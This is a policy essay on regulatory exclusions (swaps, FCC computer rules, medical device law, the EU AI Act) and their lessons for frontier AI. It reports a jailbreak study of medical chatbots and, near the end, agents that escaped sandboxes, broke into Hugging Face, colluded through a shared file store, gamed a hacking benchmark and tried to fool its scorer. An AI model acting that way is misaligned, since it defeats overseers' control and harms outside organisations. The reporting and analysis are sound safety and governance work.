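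The model also implies that firms adopt the technology too fast if they bear only part of the damage. A tax could slow them down, but it would need to differ between sectors if the most harmful uses are also the most profitable. A cruder policy is to bar the technology from the sectors where it could do the most harm until the risk has fallen, and allow it in the others. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that, in their model, some version of this policy always improves on leaving firms alone.

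Gans challenges the assumption, which he calls "lab learning", that people learn about a technology at the same rate however little they use it. He compares it with a model in which harm shows up only through real use. Suppose a technology brings benefits of 10 a year but has a 30% chance of doing damage worth 40 a year. Using it for one year loses 2 on average. But if a year of full use reveals whether the damage is real, and society can then stop, there is a 70% chance of gaining 10 in the second year. The two years together are worth 5 on average (ignoring discounting), so society should adopt the technology to find out whether it is harmful.

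This depends on being able to stop. Gans finds that if adoption is irreversible, an authority inclined to adopt should become more cautious, while one inclined to refuse may still want to allow a little use in order to learn. He is probably right that laboratory tests will miss some harms, especially those that depend on how people change their behaviour. A school can't learn from testing a chatbot how several years of use will affect its pupils' motivation.

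In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model people as learning in both ways at once. They recommend that an authority cap how much a technology can scale up in a given period and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. In their model, this policy gives the best worst-case guarantee, even if the authority doesn't know what the firm knows or exactly how the firm's interests differ from society's. Of the policies with that guarantee, it is the only one the authority would have no reason to abandon later. They leave open who should set the limit and how to enforce it.

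Koh and Sanguanmoo also judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful AI systems was premature, because those systems have not caused significant harm and scaling them up has taught people a great deal. This is evidence that learning by doing works, but a good outcome doesn't show that the risk was small at the time.

These models differ on how fast a new technology should be adopted, but none of them justifies letting it spread while nobody collects evidence about it. Acemoglu and Lensman treat each year without harm as evidence that the technology is safe, which is reasonable only if someone would notice harm when it happened.

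### A simple rule for waiting

A rough rule can show how these considerations trade off. It is illustrative, and the numbers below are invented. Waiting beats regulating now if

(1 − p) × B > p × (L + K)

where p is the chance of serious harm, B is the benefit lost to early rules, L is the harm done during the wait and K is the added cost of late re-entry. The left side is what society expects to lose by regulating something harmless. The right side is what it expects to lose by leaving something harmful alone.

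Let p be 0.2, B be 10, L be 15 and K be 5 at the start. The left side is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the right side is 0.2 × (15 + 5) = 4, so waiting is the better choice. Now suppose K grows by 60% a year, as firms invest and customers come to rely on the product. Waiting stops being better when K reaches 25, because 0.2 × (15 + 25) = 8. This fivefold increase takes ln 5 ÷ ln 1.6, or about 3.4 years.

The answer changes a lot with the growth rate and the chance of harm:

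| Yearly growth of K | Waiting pays for, if p = 0.1 | If p = 0.2 | If p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.9 years | 8.8 years | 2.8 years |
| 30% | 10.3 years | 6.1 years | 1.9 years |
| 60% | 5.8 years | 3.4 years | 1.1 years |
| 100% | 3.9 years | 2.3 years | 0.7 years |

If p is above one third, waiting isn't worthwhile even at the start. The same is true with p at 0.2 if L is 40 instead of 15, so a small chance of a very large harm can be enough to rule out waiting. Holding L fixed makes the rule favor waiting more than it should, since the harm would normally grow during the wait. The swaps market grew at close to the table's 30% rate before the 2008 crisis, though nobody has measured how fast the cost of re-entry grew with it.

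The rule fails if nobody gathers the information that would revise p. Suppose a two-year study has a two-thirds chance of lowering p to 0.05 and a one-third chance of raising it to 0.5. (The average is still 0.2, as it should be before anyone knows the result.) By the end of the study, K has grown to 12.8.

- If the study lowers p to 0.05, the left side is 9.5 and the right side about 1.4. The authority should keep waiting, and could do so until about 7.6 years after the start.
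- If the study raises p to 0.5, the left side is 5 and the right side 13.9. The authority should regulate immediately.

Without the study, p stays at 0.2. After two years the left side is 8 and the right side about 5.6, so the authority keeps waiting even if a study would have flagged the technology as dangerous. After 3.4 years it imposes rules even if a study would have largely cleared the technology. The rules it finally writes fit no better than the ones it could have written at the start, so waiting has only postponed the loss B.

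An exclusion that ends reporting therefore removes the main reason for waiting. The swaps exclusion and the FDA's policy on laboratory tests both had this flaw. The US communications regulator made a better trade-off in its treatment of computer services.

### Computer services, 1980

In the 1960s and 1970s, businesses began using telephone lines to reach computers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to decide whether the companies selling these services were common carriers, like telephone companies, and therefore required to serve everyone at fair prices. According to the advocacy group Public Knowledge, the FCC mainly feared that dominant telephone companies would use their position to take over data processing.

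In a proceeding called Computer I, the FCC first tried to separate computers that ran the network from computers at the end of the line that people interacted with, according to *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries* (Cannon, 2003). In its 1980 Computer II decision, the FCC classified services instead of machines. Telephone regulation still applied to "basic" services, which carried a customer's information from one place to another, but not to "enhanced" services, which did anything more.

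The FCC kept a good deal of control:

- Carriers that owned lines had to offer the underlying transmission to every enhanced service on the same published terms that their own services got, according to a passage reproduced on The IT Law Wiki.
- AT&T, which then owned most local telephone companies, could sell enhanced services only through a separate company.
- Other carriers had to keep separate accounts for regulated and competitive business.
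- The FCC held that enhanced services still fell within its "ancillary" jurisdiction, a looser authority than the one it had over telephone companies. A federal appeals court reviewed this arrangement in 1982, in *Computer & Communications Industry Ass'n v. Federal Communications Commission*.

A small firm selling a database that customers reached by telephone needed no licence as a telephone company. AT&T could not refuse it a line or charge it more than AT&T's own database business paid. The exclusion let the firm experiment, while the rules on lines addressed the danger the FCC understood best. Congress gave swaps dealers a similar exclusion in 2000 but kept no equivalent of the rules on lines.

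The arrangement also changed often. Computer II took five years to settle, and the FCC reopened it after four, according to Technology Futures. In Computer III the FCC replaced the separate companies with lighter safeguards. The frequent revisions no doubt annoyed the industry, but they meant the agency kept reviewing what it had excluded.

It is hard to know how much of the internet's later success this explains. Two FCC staff papers, Werbach's *Digital Tornado* (1997) and Oxman's *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet* (1999), gave restraint much of the credit, though their authors were judging their own agency's policy. Oxman still advised the agency to keep a "watchful eye" on anticompetitive behaviour, according to Computerworld's *FCC staffer advises little Net regulation*. Cannon seems about right that the FCC did not invent the internet but contributed to its success. That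 contribution included the duties it placed on telephone companies as well as the freedom it left everyone else.

### Emergency calls over the internet, 2005

By the early 2000s, companies such as Vonage were selling telephone service over broadband. At first the FCC did not require them to connect emergency calls as ordinary telephone companies did, and some offered no emergency calling at all. In several cases, customers who dialled 911, the US emergency number, could not reach an operator. A Vonage customer in Florida got a recording when she called for her sick baby, and she said the delay cost her daughter's life, according to Light Reading's *Cable Meets FCC's New VoIP E911 Requirements*.

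On 19 May 2005, the FCC ordered internet telephone companies to deliver every 911 call to the customer's local emergency operator, along with a callback number and the customer's location. The rule took effect on 29 July, and companies had until 28 November to comply, according to the FCC's *E911 Requirements for IP-Enabled Services* (2005). The deadline came 193 days after the decision, compared with more than a decade for swaps.

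The FCC could act quickly because telephone companies already connected emergency calls, so it didn't have to invent a standard, and because it covered only services that worked much like a telephone. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Enhanced 911 Services Now Mandatory for VoIP Providers* (2005) lists the four tests: the service had to allow live two-way speech, need a broadband connection, need internet-compatible equipment, and let customers both receive calls from the ordinary network and make calls to it.

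The FCC also had authority it could use. Its chairman, Kevin Martin, reasoned that the agency had already found internet calling services to be interstate and had therefore taken on responsibility for their safety, as Internet News' *FCC Mandates 911 VoIP Service* reported. That argument applied whether or not an internet call was legally a telephone call. Michael Copps, another commissioner, complained that the agency had spent so long "splitting hairs" over such categories that it had endangered the public, according to Urgent Communications' *Public safety gets its wish*.

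Companies objected that the deadline was impossible. *VoIP Off The E911 Hook* (Mark, 2005) reported that three weeks before the deadline, the FCC dropped a requirement to disconnect existing customers who lacked full emergency calling, but still barred companies from signing up new customers without it. This was a sensible compromise. Disconnecting a household would have left it with no telephone, while the ban on new sales stopped the problem from growing and gave companies a strong reason to fix it.

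Copps had a point, though. The need for reliable emergency calling was already known, and the FCC could have imposed this one duty earlier while still leaving prices and technology alone. The FCC stepped back in quickly once people had been hurt, so the case is evidence for fast correction more than for waiting.

### Broadband, 2002 to 2025

The FCC had much less success with broadband, even though it started from the same 1980 distinction. Congress wrote a version of that distinction into the Telecommunications Act of 1996. A "telecommunications service" carries information unchanged and has the duties of a common carrier, while an "information service" lets customers store, retrieve or process information without those duties.

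The 1980 rules had kept the underlying lines regulated. But cable and telephone companies came to sell internet access and the use of their own lines as a single product, and the FCC had to choose one category for it. It chose "information service", for cable in 2002 and later for telephone lines and wireless. This removed the part of the 1980 rules that had restrained the owners of the lines.

Later commissions wanted some of it back. They sought net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. The FCC tried in 2010 without changing the category, but an appeals court held that it could impose such rules only on common carriers. After that, everything depended on the label:

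| Year | FCC's category for broadband | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Information service (cable) | The Supreme Court upheld it in 2005 |
| 2015 | Telecommunications service | An appeals court upheld it |
| 2018 | Information service | The same appeals court upheld it |
| 2024 | Telecommunications service | A different appeals court struck it down in January 2025 |

Courts could approve opposite readings of the same words because they deferred to agencies on unclear laws until *Loper Bright* ended that practice in 2024. On 2 January 2025, in *Wireless Internet Serv. Providers Ass'n v. FCC*, three judges on the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit looked for the single best reading instead. They held that broadband companies offer only an information service, because the companies give customers the ability to retrieve and use information, and wrote that the decision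 would "end the FCC's vacillations".

The history also counted against the FCC. At an earlier stage of the case, Chief Judge Sutton had noted that the industry's preferred reading had been in place for all but three of the previous twenty-eight years. But the text favours the industry less clearly than that record suggests. In Marcus Spectrum's *Net neutrality*, a former FCC official writes that he thinks today's broadband would count as a basic service under the 1980 definition, because his provider delivers what he sends without changing it.

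*Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (Inside Global Tech, 2025) reports that the ruling generally leaves the FCC with no direct role in regulating broadband unless Congress acts. State net neutrality laws remain in force. It isn't clear that the public has lost much so far, since more than 90% of US households have broadband, and in 2024 the FCC had declined to apply most common-carrier rules, including price controls. But the FCC lost the ability to change its mind, which is the source of option value. An agency that plans to wait and decide later needs to be sure that a court will let it.

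### Failures are easier to remember

Excluding computer services and internet telephony from existing oversight turned out well. Two good outcomes beside several bad ones don't show that exclusions usually fail, because failures are more likely to be recorded. People write histories of crashes, lawsuits and deaths, but when an agency leaves a product alone and nothing goes wrong, nobody holds an inquiry and usually nobody writes a book about it.

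The effect on a set of cases can be large. Suppose authorities made 100 exclusions and 10 ended badly. If historians wrote about 8 of the 10 failures but only 5 of the 90 successes, a reader would find 13 cases and see a failure rate of 62%, when the true rate was 10%. These figures are also invented, but the real proportions could easily be this lopsided. The same caution applies to Cortez's finding that it usually takes a tragedy to reopen a tentative policy, because scholars have little to study when an agency quietly tightens its rules before a tragedy.

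An exclusion can also be mistaken for a success if it ends the reporting that would reveal its harm, as the FDA's experience with biotin suggests. Judgments of an exclusion can also change over time. AEI's *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (2026) reports that Reed Hundt, who chaired the FCC for much of the 1990s, now suggests that antitrust enforcement failed to anticipate the influence of the large technology platforms that grew up on the lightly regulated internet. He wants a new commission for AI, modelled partly on the FCC of the 1990s.

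Early rules can also fail in ways that are hard to see. If a regulator blocked a harmless product in 1985, the people who would have benefited don't know it, and nobody can count them. A fair comparison would need a list of new products that authorities considered at the start, both those they regulated and those they left out, and what happened to each. Without such a list, these cases are useful for understanding how exclusions go right or wrong, but not for estimating how often.

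## General-purpose AI in medical device law and the EU AI Act

The FCC sorted computer services by what they did with a customer's information, whereas medical device law sorts products mainly by what their makers intend them for. The first draft of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, also sorted mainly by intended purpose. This works well for narrow software, such as a program built to read chest X-rays. But a general-purpose model can do so many things that it has no single purpose, so it can fall outside the rules. EU legislators closed this gap while their law was still a draft, but it remains open in US device law.

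### Intended use

For chatbots, the most important part of the US definition of a medical device is its purpose: a device is "intended for use in the diagnosis" of disease, or in its cure, treatment or prevention. An app that estimates the chance of cancer from a photograph of a mole is a device, and the company selling it may need FDA clearance. A user can send the same photograph to a general chatbot and ask the same question. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) explains that the FDA does not regulate most language models because they come with a disclaimer that they are not for medical advice. This holds even if the chatbot's answer is better than the app's.

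Congress has also excluded some medical software deliberately. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed certain software functions from the definition of a device, according to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software that supports clinical decisions qualifies if it meets four conditions, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
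2. It works with medical information, such as patient records or treatment guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and decide independently.

The mole app fails the first condition. A chatbot for patients fails the third because its user is not a health professional, so this exclusion would not cover a consumer chatbot that its developer marketed for diagnosis. Consumer chatbots stay outside device law because of what their developers say they are for.

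On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on these conditions and its guidance on low-risk wellness products. Its commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Lawyers disagree about how much changed. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without review, while Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sees no fundamental shift. Covington's reading seems closer for general chatbots. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) points out that neither guidance document specifically mentions AI. A product's intended use and marketing still largely decide its status, according to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. Gonzalez and Newberger also found it unusual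 that the FDA made such large changes without asking for public comment.

The same month, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which can draw on health records that users upload. OpenAI says the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) that this disclaimer should not decide whether the product is a medical device. The FDA may infer a maker's intent from other evidence, including a product's design and what the maker knows about how customers use it. OpenAI knows that people ask its chatbots about their health, so Martin and Peile consider a failure to block requests for a diagnosis to be evidence of intent.

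The argument is plausible for a product with "Health" in its name that reads medical records. It is weaker for an ordinary chatbot, because the same reasoning could make a search engine a medical device. The FDA would also have to persuade a court, and a court has already ruled that laboratory tests are not devices. The FDA would have a better case with software, because Congress would have had no reason to exclude some software from the definition of a device if no software could be one.

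### Device-like advice from ordinary chatbots

Weissman and colleagues tested whether language models could keep their output within the limits for unregulated software when instructed to. They told 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 to act in a doctor's office as a decision support tool that the FDA had not authorised. The instructions prohibited specific diagnoses and treatment directives, especially in emergencies.

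The researchers wrote scenarios for cardiology, family medicine, immunology, neurology and psychiatry. In each, they first asked for advice on preventive care, then described an emergency such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose. Finally, they tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to get past a model's restrictions, in which a desperate intern begged for help. They ran every scenario five times, which gave 25 responses per model to each kind of request. They repeated the experiment with 48 examples from the FDA's guidance added to the instructions. The table shows how often the final response gave the kind of advice that would make software a device.

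| Request | GPT-4, instructions only | GPT-4, with FDA examples | Llama-3, instructions only | Llama-3, with FDA examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The jailbreak was unnecessary because GPT-4 had already given device-like advice in every emergency. The FDA's examples did not make either model give such advice less often in emergencies. It is unclear why Llama-3 did so much worse with those examples after the intern's plea.

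These rates measure how often advice is device-like in the legal sense, which does not necessarily make it dangerous. The FDA treats giving a specific directive in an emergency as a device function, and this includes a chatbot telling a bystander to start CPR or give naloxone for an opioid overdose. The bystander should do these things, and a chatbot that refused to say so would be worse.

Weissman and colleagues seem too generous in describing all the models' suggestions as clinically appropriate. Their sample recommendations include aspirin, from Llama-3, for a severe allergic reaction, a stroke and an opioid overdose. Aspirin does not treat an overdose, and it can make a stroke worse if the cause is bleeding. Both models are old, and newer ones may follow such instructions more reliably, but developers currently have no legal duty to show the FDA that they do.

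### Benefits, harms and clearing every use

People increasingly use general models for health decisions despite the disclaimers, according to *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Some of them probably benefit. *Bridging the gap*, a paper on using language models safely in healthcare, cites a comparison on complex real cases in which a model chose the correct diagnosis 57% of the time, compared with 36% for readers of a medical journal. In another study it cites, GPT-4 summarised clinical notes as completely and correctly as a clinician and 28 times faster. Both results come from older models, and newer ones may do better. However, a written case already contains the relevant facts, while a worried patient may leave out an important symptom.

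The evidence of harm is mostly expert judgement. EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots* reports that ECRI, a nonprofit that studies healthcare safety, ranked misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. Martin and Peile mention findings that chatbots gave misleading medical advice nearly half the time. Such a figure depends heavily on the model and the questions, and it does not show how many people were harmed. The FDA cannot easily find that out, because device law does not require the developer of a chatbot that is not a device to report injuries. The agency had the same problem when it looked for laboratory tests that biotin might be distorting.

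FDA clearance would not guarantee that a chatbot helps patients. Researchers found that only three of the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had cleared by December 2025 had been tested for whether they improved patients' health, according to The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes*. Makers usually had to show only that a device was substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

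Clearance also fits general systems badly. The FDA authorises a device for a specific use, such as predicting that a patient in intensive care will deteriorate, but a general chatbot might answer questions about thousands of conditions. If 1,000 uses each needed an application costing $250,000, the FDA's lowest estimate for a laboratory test, the developer would spend $250 million. It might then replace the model within months and have to repeat much of the work. A developer could instead try to restrict the chatbot to a few approved uses, but Weissman and colleagues found that written instructions do not reliably do this.

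They suggest that general systems may need a new kind of authorisation that isn't tied to specific conditions. They mention approving the firm instead of each product as one option, but warn that this might not guarantee safety. The argument against clearing every use is convincing, but it applies only to review before sale. A duty to report serious injuries, for example, would not require anyone to list a chatbot's uses in advance.

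The FDA has begun to consider alternatives. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, review them before sale and monitor them afterwards. It announced no new rule (FDA, 2026). According to *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026), the paper proposes judging a device by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong answer would be. The OCC chose similar criteria for banks in November.

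*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the question drew hundreds of comments. Groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for the safety of generative AI medical devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts about whether the agency has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

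The discussion paper concerns products that are already devices. The Chamber supported the two criteria but asked the FDA not to apply the word "device" to software outside the legal definition. If the FDA agrees, even excellent rules for generative devices could leave out the chatbots most people use.

### The EU's draft exclusion of November 2021

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal's heaviest duties applied to systems intended for uses the Commission considered high-risk, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets credit. The proposal then went to the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, which represents national governments.

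In November 2021, Slovenia, which was chairing the Council's negotiations, drafted a new Article 52a. Under the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), a general-purpose system would not count as having an intended purpose, and selling or using one would not trigger any of the Act's requirements. The accompanying recital, reproduced in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), gave speech recognition, translation and question answering as examples. The drafters were probably thinking more of components for other companies' products than of a chatbot with its own users.

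A reasonable argument for the exclusion was that the developer of a general system may have little influence over how another company uses it, as the Council of the European Union's *Progress report* (2021) noted. Under the draft, any company that gave the system a specific purpose and sold it for that purpose would become the responsible provider. A firm that turned a language model into a tool for screening job applicants, for instance, would have to meet the high-risk rules. Such a firm could not always do so, because it might have no access to the model's training data and no way to repair a fault in the model.

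### Before and after ChatGPT

France took over the negotiations in January 2022 and reversed course in May. Its draft deleted Article 52a and gave some duties to developers of general-purpose systems that others might use for high-risk purposes, according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). Campaigners also wanted the Act to cover general-purpose systems. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) argued that the Act had to be ready for rapid technological change.

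The Czech presidency then drafted a separate title for general-purpose systems and adapted the requirements to them (Council of the European Union (2022)). On 18 November 2022, the member states' ambassadors unanimously sent the final text to ministers for approval on 6 December (another document from the Council of the European Union (2022)). OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until 30 November, so its success cannot explain why governments abandoned the exclusion.

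The final law probably went further because of ChatGPT. In June 2023, Parliament adopted amendments that included duties for foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) presents these amendments alongside the Council's text. Negotiators then began to regulate the models as well as the products companies build with them. A late-2023 note from the Council of the European Union concluded that such rules would need central enforcement by a new AI Office, while national authorities would supervise most other AI systems.

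The outcome was uncertain until the end. Agence Europe's *'AI Act', Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that France, Germany and Italy did not support the approach to foundation models days before the last round of talks in December 2023. France had led the reversal eighteen months earlier. One draft from those talks, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), would have exempted freely published models from most of the duties. The final Act has a similar exemption, but it does not cover models that pose a systemic risk.

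### The duties and the compute threshold

The Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Since 2 August 2025, these providers have had to:

- keep technical documentation about the model
- give companies that build on the model the information they need
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
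- publish a summary of the content they used for training.

Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test those models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks the models could pose across the EU. They must report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. A code of practice describes one way to comply.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A common way to estimate this number is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it would need 1.2 × 10^25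 and exceed the threshold.

A provider cannot avoid this threshold with a disclaimer, which is a big advantage over a test based on intended use. But the amount of computation used in training is only a rough guide to danger. Developers can make a smaller model more capable by using better data or by letting it compute for longer when it answers. They could also keep a model just below the threshold, as firms do with other size limits. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model poses no such risk.

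Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This concession has an end date, unlike the FDA's concession for existing laboratory tests. It should also matter less each year, because developers replace their leading models quickly.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) lets officials demand the same access to a model as the developer's own employees have, including its source code and weights (the numbers that training produces). They may also tell the developer to switch off any logging that would reveal what they are testing. In urgent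 cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

The AI Office, part of the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

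The Act had already faced its first serious challenge in July, when OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that in September a Commission spokesperson said the Act was "fully enforced" and the Commission could even recall models.

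By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from testing. The Act's duties apply to providers that place models on the market, and a model still being tested may not have reached that stage. Slovenia's 2021 draft had also excluded AI used only for research and development, and a version of that exclusion is in the final law. The exclusion attracted much less attention than Article 52a but may matter more.

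*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also summarises an open letter urging the EU to develop its own means of checking providers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. That concern is fair, given that there are only 36 evaluators.

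Meanwhile, the EU amended the Act through a law known as the digital omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms. It also made the AI Office the main supervisor of products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and of AI within very large online platforms and search engines. The office will receive serious incident reports about the systems it supervises, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

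The result reverses the 2021 plan. The Act is now being enforced for the general-purpose models that Slovenia wanted to leave out, but the high-risk duties for software that sorts job applications, an intended use the Act was designed around, will not apply for another year.

### An open bill and a settled definition

Article 52a remained a proposal for five and a half months. By contrast, the FDA had only asked for comments on generative AI devices by late 2026. A general chatbot can still answer a question about a mole without counting as a medical device.

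The outcomes differ mainly because the EU's exclusion never became law. Negotiators were already rewriting the text, so they could drop the exclusion in another draft. No company had built a business on it and no court had interpreted it. In the United States, a developer that likes the present definition of a device keeps it unless Congress acts. The EU case is also not a re-entry like that of swaps, because general-purpose AI had never been under the Act and then left it.

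EU medical device law provides a rough check on this explanation. Its definition of a device also depends on intended purpose, and was settled before ChatGPT. General chatbots with disclaimers have mostly stayed outside it, although the same institutions were writing duties for general-purpose models at the time. Public alarm about AI was evidently not enough to change the definition. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that even when a company adapts a language model to a medical task and accepts that it is a device, the model's general abilities conflict with the way device law manages risk.

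The institutions that control settled law can change it quickly if they want to. The Commission proposed the digital omnibus on 19 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, and it was in force 250 days later. Legislators acted that fast to postpone duties that companies found burdensome. No comparable group of companies is asking Congress to classify chatbots as medical devices.

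## How far the record applies to frontier AI

Frontier models can do more than answer medical questions. How far the earlier exclusions apply to these other uses depends on how closely frontier AI resembles the technologies that were excluded. Five features seem to have mattered most in those cases: how fast the activity grew, how much of it the authority could see, whether harm was reversible and fell on people who had agreed to the risk, how heavily others depended on a few firms, and which legal powers the authority kept.

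### Five features side by side

The table scores each technology from 0 to 2 on each feature. A 0 means the feature made waiting safer, a 1 marks a mixed case, and a 2 means the feature made waiting more dangerous. The last column describes the United States in early December 2026.

| Feature | Swaps after 2000 | Laboratory tests | Human spaceflight | Computer services after 1980 | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
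| Speed of growth | 2: about 30% a year | 1: large, but over 48 years | 0: 51 flights by May 2025 | 1: spread over decades | 2: hundreds of millions of users within three years |
| What the authority could see | 2: no reports on who owed what to whom | 2: no list of tests, no harm reports | 1: public launches, private safety data | 0: carriers published terms and kept separate accounts | 1: company reports, mostly voluntary |
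| Reversibility and consent | 2: losses reached taxpayers and borrowers | 1: some needless surgery, but patient by patient | 1: deaths are final, but passengers accept the risk | 0: customers could usually change supplier | 2: outsiders bear some harm, and nobody can recall a published model |
| Dependence on a few firms | 2: 20 or 30 dealers | 0: 1,181 laboratories | 0: few firms, but other businesses don't rely on tourist flights | 2: AT&T owned most local lines | 2: about five developers |
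| Powers kept | 2: the CFTC lost nearly all of them | 1: laboratory inspections went on, but the FDA lost in court | 1: licensing and accident powers, no general passenger rules | 0: rules on lines, looser authority over the rest | 1: general law, state laws and bank examiners, but no federal frontier AI statute |

These scores are judgments, and a reader could reasonably change several of them by a point. The cases also come from a record that overrepresents failures, so the totals can't be used to estimate the odds of a bad outcome.

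The table is more useful when split in two. Growth, harm and dependence mostly come with the technology and its market, while legislators and agencies decide what an authority can see and which powers it keeps. On the first three, frontier AI scores 6 out of 6, the same as swaps, and none of the others scores above 3. On sight and powers, it scores 2 out of 4, compared with 4 for swaps and 0 for computer services. Businesses could hardly have depended more on AT&T, yet the exclusion of computer services worked, probably because the FCC kept control of the lines. Frontier AI's resemblance to swaps is therefore a reason to worry about what authorities will be able to see and which powers they will keep, which Congress has not yet settled.

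### Fast adoption and a few suppliers

OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week, less than three years after its release. A great many people can therefore come to rely on a product in less time than the 3.6 years it took after Dodd-Frank for platform trading to become compulsory for the most common swaps. User counts can't be converted into notional amounts, so this doesn't show that AI is growing faster than swaps did.

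The number of suppliers is easier to compare. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories, fewer than the 20 or 30 institutions that made up the swap dealer market. Gary Gensler, who led the CFTC while it wrote the swaps rules, raised a related concern as chair of the SEC in 2023, when he warned that financial firms might all act on the same signal because they relied on the same underlying AI model.

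But the two kinds of dependence would fail differently. AIG's trading partners faced losses because AIG owed them money. If a developer updates a language model and the new version misreads payslips, every bank using it could make the same mistake in the same week, though the banks owe each other nothing. That is closer to the common shock that Hennessey and colleagues compared to food poisoning. AI looks somewhat safer than swaps in one respect, because a bank that noticed the fault could switch to another developer's model fairly quickly, whereas nobody could replace AIG's protection in September 2008.

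### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Nobody at OpenAI noticed for about a week. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and describes what the agents did in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

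On 8 July one agent concluded that it could not solve its problem legitimately. OpenAI was running each agent in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but this agent found that it could leave messages for others in a shared file store. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting there, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. They soon worked out how to generate the answer to any problem in the set. They then mistakenly worried that the automatic scorer would fail them for cheating, and spent most of the following days trying to fool it.

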